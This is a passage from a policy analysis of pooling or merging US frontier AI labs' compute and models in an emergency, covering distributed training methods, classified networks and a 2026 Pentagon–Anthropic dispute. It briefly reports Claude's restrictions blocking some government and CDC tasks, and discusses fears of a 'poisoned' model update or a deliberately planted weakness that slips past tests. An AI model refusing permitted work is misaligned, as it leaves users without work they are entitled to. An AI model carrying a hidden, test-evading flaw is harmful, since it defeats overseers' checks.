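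A merger of all five labs would make a much bigger difference, giving OpenAI's researchers access to about 3.5 times the compute they had at the end of 2025. That is more than the 2.5-fold increase in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's success with two thirds of a rival's compute is poor evidence of how it would do with two sevenths. But the merger would add no chips, so the country would gain much less than the leading lab.

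### Delivery dates and forecast dates

The government's planned machines may arrive too late for the events that supporters of consolidation expect. In *AI 2027*, the transfer of chips is in November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a lab's researchers that year. Lux is already open, and Equinox and the Army's Texas site should be open by then, but Discovery will not open until 2029. Solstice would be ready in January 2028 if Nvidia and Oracle started on it now and took 13 months, as long as Lux took from announcement to opening.

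Each month of delay also makes a planned machine smaller relative to private ones. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest site will have the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s in November 2027, and Solstice would have 7% of its computing power. Cottier and Bye found the same ratio between Huawei's flagship data center in Inner Mongolia and Colossus 2, and treat it as a measure of how far behind China is. Epoch AI projects that SpaceX alone may add almost three times Solstice's capacity to Colossus 2 by early 2027.

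A merger, a priority order or a standby right would use chips that are already running, so none of them has to wait for construction. If the five labs had promised the government a standby right to a tenth of the compute they were using at the end of 2025, it could call on the equivalent of about 610,000 H100s, more than twice what Solstice will have. No public contract gives the government such a right.

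## Whether separately owned machines can do one job

The imagined standby pool would have chips equivalent to 610,000 H100s, spread across many buildings and serving five labs. This would hardly matter for the drug search but would matter a great deal for training a single new model.

### Why a training run stays in one place

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, the machines divide a batch of text among themselves, and each calculates how to change the model's weights so that the model predicts that machine's share better. They then average these changes, or updates, and apply the average before the next step begins. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) gives this constant exchange as the reason developers normally train a large model in one data center.

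The updates are as large as the model. A model with one trillion parameters (weights), at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of updates, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries one terabit per second, about 100 times as much as a fast business internet connection, takes 16 seconds to send them one way.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimated that one step takes about 20 seconds of computing for a model with 671 billion parameters. If the trillion-parameter model took the same time, its chips would then wait 16 seconds for the transfer, sitting idle 44% of the time. Software can shorten the wait by sending some updates while the chips are still working on others. Adding chips increases the share of time spent waiting, because doubling their number cuts the computing to 10 seconds while the transfer still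 takes 16.

Chips within a site need even faster links, because a trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one chip. Training takes about 12 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and the records used to adjust them, so the model would fill at least 150 80-gigabyte H100s. These chips pass partial results to one another many times in every training step. A pool of distant sites therefore works best if each site holds a complete copy of the model and exchanges only updates with the others.

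### Exchanging updates less often

If the sites exchange updates once every 100 steps, the 16 seconds average out to 0.16 seconds a step. The best-known way of training language models with infrequent exchanges is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), developed by Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023).

In DiLoCo, each site starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone on its own data for H steps, called inner updates. If there are M sites and site m ends up with weights θₘ, the average change is Δ = (1/M) Σ(θ − θₘ). The outer update uses Δ to move the shared weights, and every site starts again from the result.

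Suppose one weight starts at 0.500, and after 100 steps it is 0.530 at Ash, 0.510 at Birch and 0.520 at Cedar. The average increase is 0.020. DiLoCo also uses the direction of changes in earlier rounds, so if those were increases too, it might move the shared weight to 0.525 instead of 0.520. In the 2023 experiments, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

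Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three improvements to DiLoCo. The sites send the model in pieces at different times, which avoids bursts of traffic. They keep training while the pieces travel, and they send each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, chips spent 95% of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, whereas ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second to reach that level.

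At 4 bits per number, the trillion-parameter update shrinks to half a terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection could send it in about seven minutes, much less than the 33 minutes that 100 steps of computing take. So in principle, two companies could train a very large model together over a connection that many businesses already have.

Reddy's simulations suggest that the fiber itself would not be a serious obstacle. A single wavelength of light, one of dozens that a fiber can carry, could send a trillion five-bit numbers over 1,000 kilometers in a little over six seconds. But in a small language model, the run ended when errors affected one in a million of the bits that set the scale for groups of numbers, whereas far more frequent errors in the other bits did little harm.

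The main drawback of exchanging less often is that the copies diverge between exchanges, and the average of several different models may be worse than any single well-trained one. Charles and colleagues measured this with exchanges every 30 steps. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
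|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty is generally smaller for larger models, although with four copies it did not fall between 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Making up a small difference in error can take a lot of extra compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so eight equal sites would do the work of about five and a third. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the method's central limitation and explores better ways to combine the copies.

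### The largest runs so far

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across data centers in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training finished more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional exchanges. In separate benchmark tests, models trained with the method averaged 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

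The largest model that separate owners have trained together is probably Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Volunteers anywhere with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join over the internet and earn rewards for useful work (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). An average of 17 participants contributed at a time. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging heavily compressed updates for about 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

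Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size from 2023. It did worse on several tests of common sense, but it was trained on about half as much text. The two models' data and methods differ too much to isolate the effect of training over the internet, but the comparison shows that strangers with ordinary connections can train a respectable model.

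Separately owned machines are far from producing a frontier model. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the Covenant run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of 10²⁶, an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The run had at most 20 participants, so it used about 160 B200s at its peak if each brought eight, while Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwells. Nobody has published a test of DiLoCo on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The reason may be cost as much as difficulty, since a company that can afford such a run can usually afford better links.

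### One company, several sites

Frontier labs have trained models across several sites for years. The trade publication DCD reported in 2023 that Google had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, in multiple data centers. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said that the company needed more compute to train GPT-4.5 than any one of its clusters had. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

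Microsoft is now designing data centers for this purpose, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the linked sites in those two places as supporting one job. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive who put the capacity of the company's AI network at up to 400 terabits a second. If one route had all of that capacity, it could send the 2 terabytes of updates in 0.04 seconds, fast enough for the sites to exchange them at every step.

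One job may include much more than a single pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how training has become a mix of pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and producing artificial data. Microsoft's network lets the company assign these tasks to whichever site has room.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a far larger, hypothetical network of 23 data centers next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together they would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million chips, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each training step would take about five seconds, and a signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so distance alone would be a minor problem.

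The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The sites would need links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, to exchange updates in less than a quarter of a second. But the fiber and switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site.

This is good evidence that distance does not prevent joint training. However, the calculation assumes a builder that installs the same chips everywhere and arranges the fiber in advance. A government that pooled machines from five labs in an emergency would have neither advantage, and would probably have to rely on something like DiLoCo. Epoch AI also expected companies to prefer large single campuses where they could get the power, because a network of sites requires more permits and software, and its links can fail.

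### Different chips and different owners

Engineers mostly program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, AMD's with ROCm, Google's TPUs with XLA, and Amazon's Trainium with Neuron. Common programming frameworks can hide many of the differences, but a frontier lab also writes routines tuned to one kind of chip, and these may run slowly or fail on another. The chips also differ in memory, so a model that fits on eight AMD chips may need more than eight from another maker.

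DiLoCo makes this easier, because only the weights have to match between sites. Ash could train on Nvidia chips and Birch on TPUs, each with its own software, as long as both ran the same model and exchanged the numbers in the same format. Small differences in how the chips round numbers would probably do little harm, since the method already tolerates heavy rounding. But engineers would still have to write and test a fast version of the training program for each kind of chip, which could take months if they had not done it before the emergency.

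The best experiment with mixed hardware used only Google's chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained one model on eight groups of chips, four of one TPU generation and four of another. The slowest group ran 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers also added random delays.

When every group had to wait for the slowest, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. When no group waited, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. When the coordinating computer instead gave slower groups a little extra time to report while all the groups kept training, the scores recovered to 55.3 and 37.0 with no loss of working time.

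The same design would let Ash and Birch continue without restarting if Cedar withdrew its machines halfway through. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent breakdowns, Google's system did useful work 88% of the time. The fairer comparison is with the 58% for conventional training that drops broken machines and carries on, since conventional systems can already be set up to do this. Google's announcement uses a lower figure for conventional training, 27%.

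Other researchers are working on pools with less central control. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), meant partly for collaborators from different organizations, lets sites continue without making their weights match exactly after each exchange. *HeLoCo* (2026) addresses sites with unequal machines and different data. These methods could make a loose pool more practical, but the owners would still need to trust each other.

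Every site in a DiLoCo run holds a complete copy of the weights. If a developer trained its next model on machines at two other organizations, both hosts would have a copy of that model from the first day. The startup Pluralis has tried splitting the model so that each participant holds only some of its layers, which would give a host less to steal. But the participants must send intermediate results back and forth throughout the calculation, and the largest model Pluralis has trained this way has about 8 billion parameters.

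Owners also need to know that the updates they receive are sound. Covenant's organizers tested a sample of updates to see whether they improved the model, and limited how much any one participant could change it. Ash, Birch and Cedar could use similar checks to catch a software fault. A weakness planted deliberately would be harder to detect, because an update can improve the model on ordinary tests and still damage it in ways those tests don't measure.

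### Why classified machines cannot simply join

Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet or commercial data centers. Staff can bring in software and model weights through controlled transfers, but anything that leaves needs a review to make sure it contains no secrets. Joint training would require large transfers in both directions for weeks.

Outgoing updates are a harder problem than incoming ones, because a site that trains on intelligence reports produces updates that depend on those reports, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from updates. No reviewer could read 2 terabytes of numbers and confirm that they reveal nothing about the reports. Training only on public data would reduce this danger, but the classified machines would still need an approved two-way connection to the outside.

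Carrying disks between the networks would be too slow. If a courier made the trip once a day and each training step took 20 seconds, each side would take 4,320 steps between exchanges. That is more than eight times as many as in the original DiLoCo experiments, so the copies of the model would have much longer to drift apart.

A one-way arrangement is far more practical. The commercial machines can train a model, and the government can copy the finished weights onto a classified computer, as OpenAI and Los Alamos did with Venado. Staff there can use the model on secret data or fine-tune it without sending anything back. But to use all the chips for one secret training run, the government would have to move the whole run inside the protected network, with approved buildings and cleared operators at every site.

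### Which work divides well

Most work in developing and using AI needs much less communication than pretraining. The table assumes that every site may hold the model it needs.

| Work | What passes between sites | How well it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The weights once, then questions and answers | Almost perfectly |
| Data generation | The weights once, then finished text | Almost perfectly |
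| Automated research | The weights once, then code, notes and results | Very well |
| Separate experiments | Programs, data and results | Very well, if each fits at one site |
| Reinforcement learning trials | New weights regularly, and the model's attempts | Well, with one site updating the weights |
| One pretraining run | Updates to the whole model, for weeks | Poorly without fast links or a method like DiLoCo |

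Reinforcement learning falls between the extremes. The model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a program, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Machines anywhere can make the attempts, even using a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which more than 800 machines made attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. If a run on 100,000 chips had the same ratio, 80,000 could be spread among distant sites, and only 20,000 would have to stay together.

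Experiments can be divided among sites unless a single experiment needs more computing power than its site has. Researchers can see the value of some training methods only in large runs, as Davidson argued, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take Ash's 100,000 H100s only about three days at 40% of their maximum speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a month. Ash could do both without Birch or Cedar if its chips were in one place, though it would have to interrupt its other work.

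### What fast AI progress would need

A scenario like *AI 2027* depends mostly on the kinds of work that divide well. In that scenario, OpenBrain gets its research workforce by running inference on hundreds of thousands of copies of a model. The copies then need chips for experiments.

AI development has sometimes moved in this direction. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 but then trained GPT-5 with less compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did this by putting more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model, and that going further would have taken more data, time or compute for experiments. But Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, so pretraining may remain important. If the next advance depended on one run too large for any company's site, a loose pool would be at a much greater disadvantage.

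For the present mix of work, the disadvantage looks small. Ash, Birch and Cedar use about 150,000 chips for research, of which 15,000 do final training runs. Suppose they do all the final runs jointly and lose a third of that compute, as Epoch AI estimated for eight copies. They would lose the equivalent of 5,000 chips, or about 3% of their research compute. If incompatible software also kept a tenth of the other 135,000 chips idle, the total loss would rise to about 12%.

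A merger would not recover all of these technical losses, because the merged company would inherit the same buildings, distances and mixture of chips. It could order everyone to use one set of software and lay faster fiber, but both would take time, and separate companies could agree to do the same. In the earlier example, ending duplicated experiments gained 36%, three times as much as the technical losses here, so deciding who runs which experiment would matter more than the speed of the links.

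These estimates change completely if the companies keep their model weights on their own machines. Birch and Cedar have 200,000 chips between them, but none of those chips can run Ash's best model without a copy of it.

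## Whether companies would share models and accept common direction

In a merged project, a manager could order Ash's model copied to the other sites. Under a contract, Ash can refuse, and the government then has to persuade it, punish it, compel it under some law or find another supplier. The Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how this works.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

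The department trusted Anthropic with very sensitive work before the two fell out. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, it used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security customers. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not monitor deployed models, so both limits existed only as written terms.

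In fall 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged polite emails and draft clauses all winter, while both sides argued in public.

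On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. The Intercept reported that OpenAI completed its own classified agreement the same day and that Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".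 On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but no agreement followed.

Michael mainly argued that the military cannot plan around a supplier that might object during an operation. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had assured the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Hegseth also argued that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces do.

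Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He argued on technical grounds that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks on its own, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing laws were not written to address. For example, the department buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Analysts could never read all of it, but a model could use location records to work out where millions of people sleep, work and worship. "Any lawful use" would arguably permit this until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

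### What the Defense Production Act could have forced

Lin pointed out that Hegseth had made two threats that were hard to reconcile, treating Anthropic as essential to national security in one and as a danger in the other.

A priority order could probably have made Anthropic keep supplying the product it already sold. Forcing the company to remove its limits would have been legally harder. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms and that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government could have answered that the Act is broader than these rules, and that Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military. The courts did not have to decide, because Hegseth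 chose the supply chain label instead.

Even a successful order would have had limited practical value. The department already had a working copy of Claude and could have ignored the contract without Anthropic knowing. It needed the company only for permission and future models. Anthropic cannot update a deployed model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which requires its engineers' cooperation.

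The government's lawyers argued in court that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, secretly altered to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. Lin found no evidence for this fear. But if the fear is reasonable, it is also an argument against forcing a lab to cooperate, even through a merger, because the government would still depend on the same engineers for the next model.

### Two courts, two rulings

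Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had acted under two different laws.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
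| Latest known state | Permanent injunction granted in August | Request for a rehearing pending on November 20 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had unlawfully denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would. The department's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. While the department was calling Anthropic a threat, other officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, a new model with advanced cyber abilities.

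The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the department's judgment. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. They also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

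The refusals in Lin's account are weak evidence of a military danger. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority had a stronger point about unpredictability. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that description applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, and Lin wrote that the government had conceded this.

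Neither ruling requires the department to buy from Anthropic. Together they seem to let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, while preventing the government from imposing the broader ban on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's words suggest it had different threats in mind. Seventeen former officials from both parties also asked for a rehearing, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C.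 Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would.

### What it cost to replace Claude

The department seems to have finished the move in early October. Inews24, a Korean news site, relayed a BBC report of October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The department reportedly missed its original target of the end of August because so many systems contained Claude, though Qué! complained in *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) that nobody had explained the delay.

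The change took just over seven months from the president's order. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The department avoided a gap in service by continuing to use Claude during the transition. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban. Anthropic could not shut off the copies it had delivered, and it had offered to help with the transition. The transition would have been much harder if the department had accessed Claude over the internet and Anthropic had wanted to leave immediately.

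The department's loss in capability is harder to assess. Michael says troops prefer the replacements, but the department has published no comparison. A deployed model also does not improve, so if the department took no new versions of Claude after February, its classified users were working with a model at least seven months old by October.

Officials apparently had no equal substitute for Mythos in the most advanced cyber work. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly testing Mythos in the spring (Curry, 2026, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*). On May 1, the day the department announced its agreements with Anthropic's competitors, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It is unclear whether the agency still uses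 Mythos.

The label also hurt other companies. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some would have to re-engineer products built with Claude. Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue if the full ban took effect. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling on its defense agreement, so the label was a far greater threat than losing the contract. Anthropic still refused, but Lin's first injunction came within a month, so nobody knows whether the company would have held out through a year of such losses.

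### When a refusal matters

Supporters of full consolidation can point out that the government could not quickly make Anthropic comply, even by threatening much of its business. If the military had needed Anthropic's engineers for an urgent joint project, it could not have ordered them to work on it.

The dispute also supports the opposite conclusion. Three other frontier labs accepted agreements for classified use, and the department replaced a deeply embedded supplier without taking over any company. For most purposes, it got the capable model it wanted on its own terms.

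A company's refusal does more harm when no other company can supply the same thing. If Ash withdraws from the drug search, Birch and Cedar still have 200,000 chips and can finish in 15 days instead of ten. But if Ash has the only model that can design a promising drug, the other companies' chips are a poor substitute for a copy of it.

To replace a supplier, the government also needs competitors who disagree with that supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, but many of those vendors' employees share them. Curry reported that about 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to end the company's Pentagon deal, and that a senior hardware leader left OpenAI after it signed one. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If every leading lab had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them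 or use weaker models. A merger would not solve this problem, because the government would then depend on one group of engineers, who could still resign.

Separate agreements also let a company refuse one job and keep doing another. In March the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency ordered Anthropic to stop work. But Anthropic remained a Genesis Mission partner and made its $150 million pledge 13 days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. In a merged project, a dispute about weapons could have disrupted the scientific work too.

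### Early access and export controls

The government can also influence labs by controlling when they release models. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can receive, but they can also disrupt domestic sales of an online product, since the seller may not know which users are foreign. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

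An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Under a licensing law, a company needs permission before it can sell a product. A lab can legally decline to show the government its next model, but it now knows that officials can force a model off the market, so the safest course is to get their approval first.

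The main difference is that a licensing law would normally give companies a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November, according to The Information.

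This power to delay could help the government set a common direction. If several labs were racing to release models that officials considered dangerous, the government could delay all the releases, which would weaken the argument that only a merger can stop companies from racing each other. But a lab that cannot sell its model can still use it for research. Export controls do not give the government any of the lab's chips, and they would do little to make the lab work on the drug search.

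### Models that companies keep to themselves

The government may be unable to access the strongest models. Axios reported on November 24 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Access before release does not help the government if a company never plans to release the model.

The known contracts mainly give the government briefings on future models. An official might learn that a new model can do a month of research in a day, but have no way to run the model or check the claim. The redacted parts of the contracts could give the government more than briefings. Curry suggests that the department may also get private test versions of Reflection's unreleased models.

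Anthropic's Mythos model is the clearest case of early government access. The company briefed senior officials from several agencies before anyone outside Anthropic could use the model, and later gave government partners access. It did so voluntarily, while suing the government. This shows that a lab may share a powerful model with officials it trusts even while fighting others in court, but not that the government could demand the same from an unwilling lab.

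A government with access only to public models could miss the start of the kind of rapid progress described in *AI 2027*. A contract could require labs to tell officials when an internal model passes certain tests, and to let a few cleared experts use it on the lab's own machines. That would avoid creating another copy of the weights for spies to steal.

### What competitors share already

Frontier labs share hardware when someone pays for it. Anthropic and Google, for example, pay SpaceX to use its hardware. But no frontier lab is publicly known to have given a rival the weights of its best model to use.

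Research methods spread more easily because people change jobs. California, where most of the labs are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can leave Ash for Birch with years of experience in what works, though trade secret law forbids taking Ash's files or revealing its secrets. This sharing is slow and accidental. The government could speed it up by paying researchers from several labs to work together for six months, but the priority power excludes employment contracts, so each researcher would have to agree.

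Competitors have sometimes cooperated on safety. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests that each had run on the other's models. Each company gave the other access to its models but kept the weights. Such tests could help a government compare several labs' models for misalignment, as the president does in Veld's scenario.

No two frontier labs are publicly known to have combined their chips or weights for a government job. The 2020 COVID-19 consortium came closest on compute, but its members lent separate machines for separate projects. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which makes its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave national security customers help at no cost. Anthropic was sharing access to its own model with many users, and no competitor had to contribute one in return.

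### Antitrust law and section 708

Even if Ash, Birch and Cedar wanted to share what they know, antitrust law could make them hesitate. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a customer who proves harm can recover three times the damage. The companies could probably exchange findings about a security flaw. Dividing up research is riskier, because each company would be promising not to compete in some areas. An agreement to delay their next models, even for safety, could be riskier still, because it would keep better products from customers.

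Informal government approval would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support prices and later argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved of it. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* that this gave them no immunity. If companies notify the government of joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, but the companies can still lose a lawsuit.

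Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. Officials can then bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. A company that follows the agreement can use it as a defense in antitrust cases and in lawsuits by customers whose contracts the company broke because of the agreement. Section 708 stays in force even when most of the Act expires.

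During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to establish an agreement in August 2020 that let makers and distributors of medical supplies share information and coordinate where the supplies went. Without it, two mask distributors that agreed which hospitals each would serve might have looked like a cartel dividing up customers. The agreement took effect about five months after the president declared a national emergency. The computing consortium had taken only about a week to form, largely because its members did not have to coordinate their businesses.

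Competing shipping lines already commit vessels to the military for emergencies, and plan with it in advance, under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which relies on section 708. AI companies could commit chips in the same way. A second agreement could cover research, with a government official leading the meetings where Ash, Birch and Cedar decided who would run which experiments. In the earlier example, ending duplicated experiments increased the country's useful research by 36%.

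The government does not appear to have made such an agreement with the frontier labs. The labs would have to negotiate it before a crisis to have it ready, and each would worry about revealing more than it learned. Section 708 could let Ash give Birch its model with much less fear of an antitrust suit, but Ash would still be helping a competitor. The government would have to make that worthwhile, perhaps by paying for the model or by promising that Birch would use it only for the drug search and delete it afterward.
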